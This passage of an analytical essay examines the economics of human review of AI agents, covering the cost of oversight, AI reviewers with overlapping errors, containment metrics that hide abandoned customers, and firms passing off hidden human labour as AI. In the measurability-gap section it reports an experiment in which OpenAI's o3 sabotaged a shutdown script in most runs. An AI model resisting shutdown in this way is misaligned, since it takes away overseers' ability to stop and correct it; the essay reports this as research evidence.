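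If oversight costs 75 cents of every dollar and tokens cost 25, halving the price of tokens saves 12.5 cents and raises oversight's share to 86%. Free tokens would save only 25 cents, whereas halving the cost of oversight saves 37.5. A manager who wants further savings will therefore look for them in review, and McKinsey advises companies to reduce exception rates and simplify reviews. ANI's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* describes later McKinsey advice that could cut costs by more than half, partly by checking a sample of outputs instead of every one. McKinsey added that regulated banks should treat this as a decision about compliance and risk as well as efficiency.

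The 70–75% figure is less reliable than its frequent repetition suggests. McKinsey doesn't explain how it calculated the figure, which leaves out fixed costs such as the data scientists who maintain the agent. The figure also covers only one kind of task, and McKinsey notes that agents that write code use far more tokens. Bautzer reports in *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* that spending on tokens could easily reach 20% of banks' total labor costs, partly because agents use tokens to communicate with each other. Review is therefore probably the largest running cost for some tasks but a minor one for others.

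A company can afford human review even when it makes up a large share of costs. In McKinsey's illustrative example of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee five to seven agents, and the cost per customer falls from $50–150 to $10–30.

Cheap agents don't always justify cutting review, either. ANI reports that one bank set a minimum accuracy of 80% when it tested AI outputs for bringing in new customers. If an agent got 20% of its cases wrong, a bank that bore only half the loss would still save money by paying for the $3 review whenever the total loss from a mistake exceeded $37.50.

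### Delay and competition

A review also makes the customer wait. If 1% of applicants give up while they wait for a reviewer, and each would have earned the bank $200, the delay costs the bank $2 a case. That raises the cost of a review to $5, so the bank would skip it even if it bore all of the loss from errors. But an applicant who gives up will often open an account at another bank, which then earns most of the $200. The delay therefore costs the bank more than it costs society as a whole, which makes the bank too reluctant to review.

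Some human reviews delay work without any benefit. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB argues that banks should find out which human checkpoints catch serious problems and which only slow the work down. This is sensible, but a checkpoint can be useful even if it rarely catches a mistake. In the bank example, only one review in 250 catches a mistake, and the reviews are still worth more than they cost.

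Unlike delay, competition puts pressure only on companies that review more than the formula recommends, out of caution or conscience, because they pay for the extra reviews out of profits. A company that already follows the formula has no reason to change when a rival skips its reviews. Computer Weekly's *Banks’ AI cost-cutting benefits won’t last, will ‘erode’ profits* reports that McKinsey expects competition to pass most of banks' savings from AI on to their customers. That would leave banks less profit to pay for voluntary checks.

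Customers will probably choose a cheaper, careless bank over the careful one, even when the careful one is a better deal, because they can see the price but not the error rate. Reviews cost the careful bank $3 a case but save it $2 of its own losses, so it has to charge only $1 more than a careless rival. They also save the customer $2 of losses, so she would be $1 better off paying the higher price.

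Companies can put the same pressure on themselves. Human review of code declined at the software company that told its engineers to double their output.

### The measurability gap

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that unverified work will spread through the whole economy. Their argument starts from two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and companies use an agent once it costs less than a person's wage. The cost of verifying a task depends on people:

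cost to verify = wage × time until the result is known / checker's experience

Experienced checkers can judge a result sooner, but they also earn more. If their wages rise faster than their experience saves time, checking gets more expensive. A company verifies a task only if the cost is below its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for safety. In the bank example, that budget is $2 for the bank and $4 for everyone together.

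Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. They expect the gap to widen because computing power grows much faster than human time and experience. In the invented figures below, agents learn to do 40 more tasks out of 100, while the number people can afford to check stays the same.

| Tasks out of 100 | Before | After |
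|---|---|---|
| Agents can do them cheaply | 40 | 80 |
| People can afford to verify them | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 30 | 45 |
| Measurability gap | −10 | 30 |
| Agents can do them cheaply but nobody can afford to verify them | 10 | 35 |

The last row matters most, and Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap measures it only roughly. Ten tasks are already in the danger zone when the gap is negative, because agents can't yet do some of the tasks that people can verify. They argue that companies will use agents for the tasks in the last row anyway if their share of the cost of failure is smaller than the cost of checking.

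The least controversial claim is that automation keeps getting cheaper, although the total cost of a job can rise while the price of a token falls. McKinsey estimates that an agent's task can use about 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code, and that about 60% of the cost of such a task goes to refining answers, which includes checking and repairing them. Part of what Catalini and colleagues would count as the cost of automating is therefore already a cost of checking.

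Their claim about verification is much easier to challenge. They write that a check that becomes measurable, such as an automatic test of software, "is immediately economically reclassified as execution". Under this definition, automation can't make verification much cheaper, because a check stops counting as verification once it is automated. But the company still saves human time. Bun's million automatic checks let one person accept a translation that he could never have read.

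The formula also makes slow feedback look too expensive. A bank employee who approves a loan may wait two years to learn whether it was a good decision, but she can approve hundreds of others in the meantime. Catalini and colleagues count the waiting time because she remains responsible for an error that nobody has found. That risk is real, but it belongs in the expected loss, and multiplying the wait by her hourly wage exaggerates it.

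A company can also measure how well its agents do a type of work by auditing a random sample, whatever the volume. Catalini and colleagues expect better monitoring tools to lower the cost of verification, so they claim only that checking will get cheaper more slowly than automation. The software company fits that weaker claim, since its output of code grew much faster than its reviewers' comments.

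A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because neither cost in the model depends on how often the agent is wrong. If agents do ten times as much unverified work with a twentieth of the error rate, they make half as many mistakes. Catalini and colleagues assume that agents will instead drift further from what people want as the gap widens. They cite experiments, including one in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, or 7 of 100 when instructed to allow the shutdown. These experiments show that a model may pursue a measurable goal against its users' wishes, but not that this tendency grows as checking becomes scarcer. The prediction that the gap will widen also relies partly on a forecast that companies will train fewer experts.

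Companies will rationally deploy unverified agents if they don't bear the full loss from mistakes. Suppose an agent saves a company $10 a case compared with work by hand, checking its work is too expensive, and its mistakes cost an average of $15 a case. If the company bears half the loss, it saves $10, loses $7.50 and uses the agent, although everyone together is $5 worse off. If it bore the whole $15, it would keep doing the work by hand. The harm in this example comes from how the loss is divided, and a different division would prevent it even if checking stayed just as expensive.

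### Letting AI check the agents

Companies usually try to save money on review by putting an AI reviewer between the agents and the people. Suppose the bank pays 10 cents a case for an AI model that reads them all and sends the most suspicious 10% to a human reviewer. She catches 80% of the errors that reach her, as before.

| Arrangement | Cost per case | Errors caught | Loss prevented per case | Bank's half |
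|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every case | $3.00 | 80% | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| AI reviewer sends her 80% of the errors | $0.40 | 64% | $3.20 | $1.60 |
| AI reviewer sends her 20% of the errors | $0.40 | 16% | $0.80 | $0.40 |

With a good AI reviewer, the bank pays for human review it would otherwise skip, and everyone gains more than if a person read every case. But an AI reviewer that overlooks the same things as the agent might find only a fifth of the errors, and the arrangement is then barely worth its cost to the bank.

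The bank may not notice the difference. In 10,000 cases with 50 errors, the person now finds only eight. If the bank believes that the AI reviewer sends her 80% of the errors, it concludes that there were about 12 and that its agents' error rate is 0.125% instead of 0.5%. A full human review then seems to prevent $1 in losses instead of $4, which looks like good evidence for cutting review further. Only a random audit that bypasses the AI reviewer would reveal the mistake.

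Catalini and colleagues build this danger into their model as a "correlation penalty", which makes agents drift much faster when AI does the checking. They assume the penalty is large but don't measure it. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI models' errors overlap, with mixed results.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that, according to his logs, Claude had written. Two separate reviews by the same model found about 43% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model together found about 57%. The best explanation may be that the outside model was simply a better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model. A cheap outside model did no better than the original one, which matters to a company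 that wants AI review to save money.

Song could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews in his experiment. He also planted errors instead of using ones the writing model had made itself, so the experiment may understate how often a model overlooks its own mistakes.

Other results suggest that using a different model as the reviewer helps less than a company might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. On one set of tests, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to Song. On a question with three wrong options, independent wrong guesses would match about a third of the time. So the most accurate AI reviewers, which companies would most like to use, may also be the most likely to share the agent's mistakes.

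Choosing a different kind of AI may not solve this either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares two kinds of AI grader, language models and cheaper, faster models built for making decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and using the two in sequence brought only small gains. Disagreement among the human graders may explain part of the overlap, and grading written work differs from checking an agent's payments.

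AI review can still outperform human review. In Anthropic's planted test, the automatic check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. The danger is that a company overestimates the AI reviewer and removes the human checks that would have shown the AI's limits. AI review also takes resources. ANI's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%* reports McKinsey's estimate that banks may need to devote 30–50% of a network of agents to quality checks and to making decisions traceable.

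### Liability, insurance and customers who leave

Legal liability can make a company bear more of the loss. If the bank has to compensate its customers in full, the $3 review saves it $4, so it will pay for the review. In Catalini and colleagues' terms, liability raises the verification budget. But the bank pays only when a customer notices the mistake and can trace it to the bank. If customers claim only half of their losses, the bank bears 75% of the total, and the review saves it no more than the $3 it costs.

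Catalini and colleagues also expect insurance to raise the budget, but this depends on how the insurer sets its price. If the bank pays the same premium whether or not it reviews cases, a review saves it nothing. The insurer could offer a discount for reviewing, but if the bank is liable for only half of the losses, each review saves the insurer $2, so it won't offer the $3 needed to cover the bank's cost. With full liability, each review saves the insurer $4, and a discount of $3.50 would leave both better off. Insurance therefore encourages review only if the law makes the bank responsible for most of the loss and the insurer can check that reviews take place. Catalini and colleagues accordingly want companies to report incidents in a standard way and keep records of agents' actions that outsiders can audit.

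There is some evidence that liability already affects what companies do. Bautzer reports that most banks block outside AI agents from making transactions for customers because of potential liability. The banks block these agents instead of reviewing what they do, so liability may reduce the use of agents without increasing the number of human reviews.

Customers also want limits on agents. In a McKinsey survey of retail banking customers, 72% of those who use AI said they would let a banking agent carry out one financial task, but they would cap payments made without approval at $500. In practice, they may behave differently when each approval interrupts them.

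Companies also reverse course when the losses are their own and large enough. McKinsey's *One year of agentic AI*, which draws on more than 50 McKinsey-led projects, mentions companies that are rehiring people where agents have failed. The rehiring is weak evidence about review, because an agent can fail at a job however many people check its work.

Such corrections also depend on somebody noticing the losses. At the software company, the share of code changes that developers later undid didn't rise as human review fell, so that measure gave managers no reason to restore review. A shop has even less reason to restore review after wrongly refusing a refund, because if the customer gives up without complaining, the shop's accounts show only that it paid out less.

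## Containment rates and the suppression of escalation

Companies commonly judge AI customer-service agents by their containment rate, the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a human employee. A customer who gives up can therefore make a company's automation look better. Call centers used the measure before chatbots existed. *What is Containment Rate?*, a blog post by My AskAI, which sells AI support, traces it to automated phone menus, where a caller who hung up in frustration counted as contained, just like one who got an answer.

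Suppose the online shop also runs a help line that gets 10,000 contacts a week. If 8,000 of them end without reaching an employee, containment is 80%. If 1,500 of those 8,000 customers gave up or had to come back, the AI agents solved only 6,500 problems, or 65% of all contacts. The resolution rate is the share of all contacts that end with the customer's problem solved, whether by an AI agent or an employee. If employees solve 1,700 of the 2,000 cases that reach them, the resolution rate is 82%.

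The containment rate and the resolution rate can move in opposite directions. Suppose the shop makes its employees harder to reach, and 1,000 of the 2,000 customers who would have spoken to one stay with the agents. The employees would have solved 850 of those cases, but the agents solve only 200. Containment rises to 90% and the resolution rate falls to 75.5%.

Companies also talk about deflection, which usually means that a customer never contacts the staff, for example because she found the answer on a help page. Deflection is even harder to measure, since the company has to estimate how many people would otherwise have called. The terms overlap enough that Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, explains in its documentation how deflection, automated resolution and two other rates differ.

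### Counting the customers who gave up

Customers often stop typing both when they are satisfied and when they have given up. Decagon, another seller of AI agents, acknowledges that a loose definition of containment includes "frustrated abandonments", because it counts every session in which nobody pressed the escalation button. Its stricter definition counts a session only if the customer confirms that the problem is solved, or doesn't contact a person within a set time, typically 24 hours. Parloa's *What is containment rate in a contact center?* suggests watching for repeat contacts within seven days. Auralis' *Containment rate* excludes abandoned conversations, but a company that does this still has to work out which silent customers gave up.

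To see how much the definition matters, suppose that 3,000 of the help line's 8,000 contained customers confirm that they got what they needed, and 3,500 get it but leave without saying so. Another 900 give up for good. The other 600 come back: 300 within a day, 200 later that week and 100 after that.

| What the shop counts as contained | Customers counted | Rate | Mistakes in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
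| Everyone who didn't reach an employee | 8,000 | 80% | Includes 1,500 unsolved problems |
| The same, without those who return within 24 hours | 7,700 | 77% | Includes 1,200 unsolved problems |
| The same, without those who return within seven days | 7,500 | 75% | Includes 1,000 unsolved problems |
| Only those who confirm | 3,000 | 30% | Leaves out 3,500 solved problems |

None of these methods gives the true figure of 65%. Waiting longer for customers to return helps only a little, because most of those with unsolved problems have given up. It also works only if the shop can tell that Tuesday's caller used the chat on Monday.

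Even a customer's confirmation can be wrong. The customer whom an airline agent told about an imaginary $686 refund might well have thanked it. Records in a second system are better evidence, and according to Fini's *Chatbot containment rate*, a company can use them to verify a password reset or a cancelled order. For everything else, the shop needs an audit. If it picks 200 contained contacts at random, checks the records and phones the customers, it should find about 38 unsolved problems, enough to show that the 80% figure is far too high.

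### Paying the vendor by the resolution

The definition of a resolution also affects bills. Intercom charges 99 cents when its AI agent, Fin, resolves a conversation. A conversation counts as resolved when the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory or "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance", which Intercom calls an "assumed resolution". According to Fin's website, "Ok thanks" counts as a confirmation, while a follow-up question or a request for a person counts as asking for more help. Intercom charges only if Fin has given an actual answer, and only once per conversation.

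If every contained contact at the help line met this definition, the shop would pay $7,920 a week, including $1,485 for problems that Fin hadn't solved. It would effectively pay about $1.22 for each solved problem. That is still far less than the $4 in wages for a six-minute case, so the shop may not object.

A company that uses Fin still pays for a resolution if one of its employees notices that Fin's answer was wrong and writes to the customer to correct it, unless the customer had asked for more help. In the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, Intercom's staff retracted an earlier statement that an employee's reply would cancel the charge.

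Zendesk applies an additional test. According to one of its help pages, it counts an automated resolution after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI evaluation has confirmed that the bot's response was relevant. According to another, a language model reads the conversation and checks whether the request "was actually satisfactorily resolved", and Zendesk doesn't charge for conversations that fail. This should remove many obvious failures, though in May 2024 a user in the thread *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* asked why resolutions included conversations where the customer "just left". The check covers only the text, so it could pass a conversation in which an agent promised a refund and never paid it.

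A vendor that earns 99 cents when the customer leaves and nothing when she asks for a person has a reason to make asking a little harder. But a vendor that charges for every conversation has less reason to care whether its agent helps anybody, so charging by resolution may still be an improvement. *Intercom Fin AI Pricing Explained*, published by Intercom's competitor My AskAI, reports that Intercom also charges for a handoff to a person when it ends a procedure the client has set up.

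The shop's own incentive is probably stronger. When it kept those 1,000 customers away from its employees, it saved $4 on each and paid the vendor 99 cents, for a total gain of $3,010. It also left 650 more customers with unsolved problems. The shop still gains as long as each of those 650 costs it less than $4.63 in repeat contacts and lost business.

### Making a person harder to reach

A company can suppress escalation without telling its agent to refuse transfers. It can remove the phone number from its website, so that customers have to get past the chat to reach a person. It can also have the agent repeatedly ask customers to rephrase the problem. If each extra attempt before a transfer lost 10% of the customers who want a person, about 540 of the help line's 2,000 such customers would leave after three attempts. Containment would rise from 80% to 85%, even though the agent had solved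 no more problems.

Extra attempts sometimes work, and a customer who asks for a person straight away may have a question that the agent could answer in seconds. The shop can check this by comparing how many customers each attempt helps with how many it loses. It can't use the containment rate for this, because the rate goes up whether a customer is helped or gives up.

Understaffing has the same effect as hiding the phone number. If 60 customers an hour ask for a person and the employees can help 50, the line grows until about ten an hour give up. The line then stops growing, and a manager may conclude that there are enough employees. If the agent announces a 40-minute wait before transferring a customer and she closes the chat, she also counts as contained. A company can shorten the line further by raising the risk of error at which its agents escalate.

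In its 2023 report, *Chatbots in consumer finance*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned about "doom loops" of repetitive jargon "without an offramp to a human customer service representative" (quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2023). The report also said that customers who found an offramp might then face unreasonable waits, according to CUCollaborate's *CFPB Says Chatbots Must Comply With Consumer Protection Laws*. The loops occurred partly because some chatbots responded only to specific words. Agents built on language models understand far more, so they should cause fewer such loops, but they can also keep a customer talking for longer.

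### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Fortune (2024) reported in February 2024 that the AI assistant of the Swedish payments company Klarna was handling two thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna said that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25% and that the average conversation lasted two minutes, down from 11. A fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence that problems were solved than a containment rate is, because people with unsolved problems tend to come back. But repeat inquiries would also fall if some customers had given up, and abandoned conversations would shorten the average.

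In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). He also said customers should know "there will be always a human if you want" (PYMNTS, *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*). He did not quantify the loss of quality in these remarks.

This retreat from AI, as people have called it, was limited. Klarna still didn't replace employees who left, except by hiring freelance customer-service agents for its outsourced operation. According to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, the company said by early 2026 that its assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents. The change seems to be that customers who want a person can get one, while the AI still does much of the work.

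Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a decision to cut jobs because the work still needed doing. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because a new voice bot was answering customers' calls (both figures are from American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*). The bank said the bot was reducing the number of calls. The union said in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. It took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

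The bank then confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to decide it no longer needed the 45 jobs. People Matters reported that it apologized to the employees and said its review had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors. The bank didn't say that the union was right about the calls, which can rise for reasons unrelated to a bot. The overtime was still a useful check, because a bot that solves customers' problems should leave the staff behind it with less to do, and their workload is much harder to misread than a dashboard.

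### The case for containment

Many contacts are simple, and few people would want to wait for an employee to tell them when a shop opens. In Forrester's *Total Economic Impact*, a study of Zendesk's products, AI agents resolve 30% of inquiries at a composite company, mostly routine ones about order tracking, order updates and opening hours. Better help pages and products also reduce the company's contacts by 25%. The company is a constructed example, and vendors use such studies to sell their products, so these figures aren't evidence of typical results.

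Without an AI agent, customers usually can't reach a person at once. If the share of customers who reach an employee rose from 20% to 40%, the help line would need another 200 hours of staff time a week, or customers would wait longer.

Customers' preferences are less clear. CBS News' *New bill aims to protect American call center jobs* reports that about 70% of Americans find automated phone systems frustrating compared with human support. The question concerned phone systems, which many people know as menus of numbered options, and didn't cover whether respondents would wait 20 minutes to avoid one.

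An experiment could settle most of this for a particular company. The shop would show a random half of its customers a button for reaching a person from the start, with the current waiting time beside it, and require the other half to try the agent first. A few weeks later it would check its records and call customers to find out whose problems had been solved, how long that took including waits and repeat contacts, and who had stopped buying. About 600 customers in each group should be enough to distinguish a resolution rate of 82% from one of 75.5%. If the button raises waiting times and barely improves the resolution rate, the defenders of containment are right. If it helps mainly with billing disputes, the shop can offer it for those.

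### Rights to reach a person

Lawmakers have begun to give customers a right to a person without waiting for such data.

| Rule | What it gives the customer | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive on financial services sold at a distance | A person, free of charge, before the contract, and afterwards in justified cases | In application since June 19, 2026 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | A person, for existing customers whose problem remains unsolved | Proposal of November 11, 2026 |
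| US Keep Call Centers in America Act | Transfer to a person in the United States | Bill before Congress |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | A person on request, at large companies and basic services | In force, with a deadline of December 28, 2026 for companies to adapt |

The EU directive covers customers who deal with chatbots or automated financial advice. According to the European Parliament's summary, a customer can always ask for a person during business hours before she signs a contract. Afterwards she can do so only if the request is justified and doesn't place an undue burden on the company. The right is therefore strongest before the sale, when the company already has a good reason to talk to her.

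Before the Digital Fairness Act was proposed, the law blog Inside Privacy explained that EU law outside financial services did not let a company offer a chatbot as its only contact channel, but gave customers no general right to speak to a person. The act would let companies keep their chatbots but require them to let existing customers who can't find a solution speak to real staff, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. If the company's own AI agent decides whether a customer has found a solution, an "assumed resolution" might be enough to deny her access to staff.

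The proposal allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, but neither the Parliament nor the member states have taken a position on it. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. Legal 500's *Inside The EU’s Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026) puts that at the end of 2028 at the earliest, so companies may have until the end of 2029.

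The Biden White House announced in August 2024 that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would start work on a rule letting customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but the bureau had not issued one when the administration left office in January 2025. That July, Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act. It would require companies to tell customers at the start of a contact if they are dealing with AI or with somebody abroad, and to transfer them to a person in the United States if they ask. Companies would also have to certify their compliance to the Federal Trade Commission every year, according to TCPAWorld's *TALK TO A HUMAN OR PAY THE PRICE* (2025).

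The bill is also meant to protect jobs, and it would cut off federal grants to companies that move call centers abroad. Charlie Mitchell (2025), in *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support*, reports that industry analysts warn the bill may create more problems than it solves. One risk is that a company could transfer everyone who asks for a human and still leave them in a long line.

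Spanish law bars fully automated customer service and requires companies to provide a person on request, according to the legal publisher Tirant (2025). It applies to large companies and to providers of basic services such as electricity, transport and banking. It also sets a three-minute limit for answering calls, which advisers interpret differently. Clifford Chance's *Píldoras legales sobre protección de consumidores (I)* (2026) presents the limit as an average, while the consultancy Monlex tells companies to prepare to answer 95% of calls within three minutes.

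By Erlang's formula, a desk with an average of 25 people busy on six-minute calls needs 27 on duty to keep the average wait below three minutes, but 22% of callers will still wait longer. Answering 95% within three minutes takes 29 people. Both numbers are below the 30 that the square-root rule gives with a margin of one, so the limit would not greatly burden a company that already staffs its lines properly.

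The limit may not apply to the wait for a person, though. Clifford Chance explains that a company has answered a call once the caller can give her reason for calling and ask for personal attention. A voice agent could probably meet that standard in seconds and then leave her waiting for a person for any length of time. Monlex stresses a rule that may be more useful, which is that a bot must let the caller switch to a person from the start and at any time. If switching is that easy and the people do answer, a customer who leaves without asking for one has probably got what she needed.

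## Services sold as AI that depend on hidden workers

Some companies lead buyers or investors to believe that software does the work, when people do a material part of it. This is pseudo-automation.

The human part of a service is material if knowing about it would change somebody's decision. An investor cares because a service that needs a person for every order saves little money as it grows. A shopper may not care unless the worker can see her address and card number.

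Several arrangements look similar but don't meet both conditions. Waymo says openly that people advise its cars, although it keeps the number of requests secret. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person plays the part of software that doesn't exist yet, so that designers can see how people would use it. Nobody is buying the service, though, and researchers normally explain the deception afterwards. Workers who label images to train a model don't produce the service's results, so the service would still run if they stopped working, whereas a pseudo-automated service would stop or get much worse without its workers.

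Pseudo-automation is also narrower than "AI washing", the usual term for false claims about AI. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that it said had advertised AI abilities they didn't have. *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, summarizes both cases, which concerned missing technology, not hidden workers.

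### Launching before the software is ready

Pseudo-automation often starts when a company launches software that still fails on most cases, sends the failures to low-paid remote workers, and expects the escalation rate to fall. If it falls soon enough, the workers end up handling only exceptions and the company's claims about its AI become true.

Suppose a shopping service earns $1 per order, takes 10,000 orders a day and spends 10 cents an order on computing. A person needs six minutes to complete each order that the software can't. That labor costs $4 at the refund desk's wages of $40 an hour, or 80 cents if the company hires remote workers at $8 an hour.

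| Orders that need a person | People needed, at six hours a day each | Cost per order with local staff | Cost per order with remote workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 167 | $4.10 | $0.90 |
| 70% | 117 | $2.90 | $0.66 |
| 5% | 8 | $0.30 | $0.14 |

With local staff, the company loses $1.90 per order when people place 70% of orders, and it can't break even until that share falls to 22.5%. With remote workers, it makes 34 cents per order at 70% and would still make 10 cents if people placed every order. It can therefore launch immediately, long before its description of the service is true.

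Cheap labor also weakens the incentive to automate the service. Cutting the share of orders that need a worker from 70% to 5% saves $2.60 an order with local staff but only 52 cents with remote workers. If the engineers who improve the software cost $5 million a year, the savings cover that cost at about 5,300 orders a day with local staff and about 26,000 with remote workers. At 10,000 orders a day, this company would make more money by keeping the remote workers and dismissing the engineers, unless it needs the engineers to attract investors.

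The rate may also get stuck, because stores redesign their websites and each redesign can defeat software that used to work. If the engineers fix a fixed share of the remaining exceptions each month, the rate settles at:

long-run escalation rate = new exceptions per month, as a share of orders / share of exceptions fixed per month

Suppose they fix a fifth of the exceptions each month, while redesigns create new ones in 1% of orders. The exception rate falls from 70% to below 10% within a year and settles at 5%. If redesigns instead create exceptions in 10% of orders each month, the rate settles at 50% and the promise is never met. Adding new stores quickly has the same effect as redesigns, so a company that expands fast to please investors may be postponing the automation it promised them.

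### The shopping app Nate

The app Nate offered to buy anything from any online store with a single tap. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC sued him. He has pleaded not guilty, and the claims that follow are allegations.

In February 2020 an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger how often a person had to get involved. He replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), contractors, mostly in the Philippines, were then placing almost all the orders by hand. The fund invested $4 million about five weeks later. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially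 zero".

The fund had also tried the app, and the purchase went through. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors, so that workers could complete those investors' orders promptly. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he restricted access to an internal dashboard showing the true automation rate and called the figures a trade secret.

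Nate's software improved in the fall of 2021, when the company's engineers built simpler programs, or bots, that completed a significant portion of orders on websites they had been trained for. That may be why Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud* cites earlier reporting that people handled between 60% and 100% of Nate's transactions in 2021. But Saniger had warned investors in his pitch that bots crash whenever a store adds a product or changes its design, which is the problem that keeps an escalation rate from falling.

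After a June 2022 news article questioned Nate's technology, Saniger allegedly said that the company used people only for payment risks, data labeling, training and certain "edge cases". Using people that way would have been ordinary exception handling, which is not fraudulent. The charges depend on how much of the work people did and what he told investors about it.

Nate closed in January 2023, and its investors lost tens of millions of dollars. The criminal case has not reached a verdict. Quinn Emanuel reported in June 2026 that the court had scheduled a conference for November 5, 2026, and described the case as the first of its kind heading toward trial instead of a settlement.

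### Drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. It claimed the system eliminated human order taking, but according to the SEC, workers mainly in the Philippines and India processed the vast majority of orders placed through the version built on Presto's own technology. At first, a person had to step in on every order and enter it, according to the SEC order quoted by the law blog Cooley PubCo (2025).

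In August 2023, Presto said its system took over 95% of orders "without any human intervention". Four months later, Gizmodo found, it had changed this to up to 95% "without any restaurant staff intervention", while its filings disclosed that people helped with about 70%. Both later figures could be true, since remote workers aren't restaurant staff. I would still call this a borderline case, because anyone who read the filings knew about the workers, but a restaurant manager who read only the advertising would probably have thought software handled the orders by itself.

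In 2024 Presto launched a version without the remote workers, which refers an order to a restaurant employee if the software gets stuck. Its interim chief executive, Gee Lefevre, argued that the remote workers had been stepping in too early, according to Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*. If he was right, the 70% figure overstated how often the software would have failed. But Presto also let the software continue at lower confidence, which lowers the escalation rate without improving the software. Employees paid by the restaurants handled the difficult orders that remained. The SEC settled with Presto in January 2025 and imposed no civil penalty, according to The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability.

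### Amazon's stores without cashiers

Amazon's Just Walk Out technology uses cameras and shelf sensors to identify what shoppers take, and charges them after they leave. In April 2024, when Amazon said it would remove the system from its American grocery stores, stories spread that people in India had been watching shoppers.

The headlines about Amazon's Just Walk Out came from an article Theo Wayt had published almost a year earlier. In The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature*, he complained that the retelling had distorted it. He had reported that in mid-2022 Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India whose jobs included labeling images and videos and double-checking some transactions. Retail Insight Network quoted his reporting that the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against an internal target of 20 to 50.

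Amazon called reports that it relied on remote reviewers "erroneous" and said that its staff labeled data and didn't watch live video to generate receipts. According to Entrepreneur, a spokesman told Retail Dive that employees looked into only a "small minority" of visits. Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, gave the most detailed account to Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*. He said people check a receipt when the system's confidence falls below a threshold, and also check a sample because the system "can't audit itself". He thought the figure of 700 sounded high. He said that in the early days of its large stores, Amazon labeled a significant portion of the transactions for training, but not while shoppers waited for receipts.

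These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If most of the 700 reviews were labels added afterwards, the receipts could have been largely automatic, with people handling exceptions and auditing the system, as Kumar describes. If most were checks that had to be finished before a receipt could be sent, people did a material part of the work. The share of receipts that people check would settle the question, but Kumar declined to give that figure. I don't think the evidence justifies calling the system pseudo-automation.

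The reasons for the withdrawal are also in dispute. Retail Insight Network blames labeling that took too much labor for too little improvement. Kumar says people on a big grocery trip want to see a running total. But an Amazon spokesman also said that changes to the stores' layouts and products would have required significant retraining, so a steady supply of new exceptions may have been part of the problem. Amazon kept selling the system to small shops in airports and stadiums, which carry fewer products.

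### Builder.ai and the robot with a remote operator

Builder.ai, a London company that built apps for businesses, became insolvent in May 2025 after raising more than $450 million. It advertised an AI assistant called Natasha, and a claim soon spread that Natasha was really 700 engineers in India. Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, spoke to former employees and rejected the claim. The company employed hundreds of engineers, but they built customers' apps as software developers, and other staff developed a real tool that generated code.

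An older accusation has more support. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company, then called Engineer.ai, had exaggerated its use of AI and relied mostly on human engineers. People clearly did a material part of the work, but the extent to which customers and investors believed otherwise is still disputed. The immediate cause of the company's collapse seems to have been financial. It had cut its estimate of 2024 sales to about a quarter of the earlier figure, and a lender then seized most of its cash.

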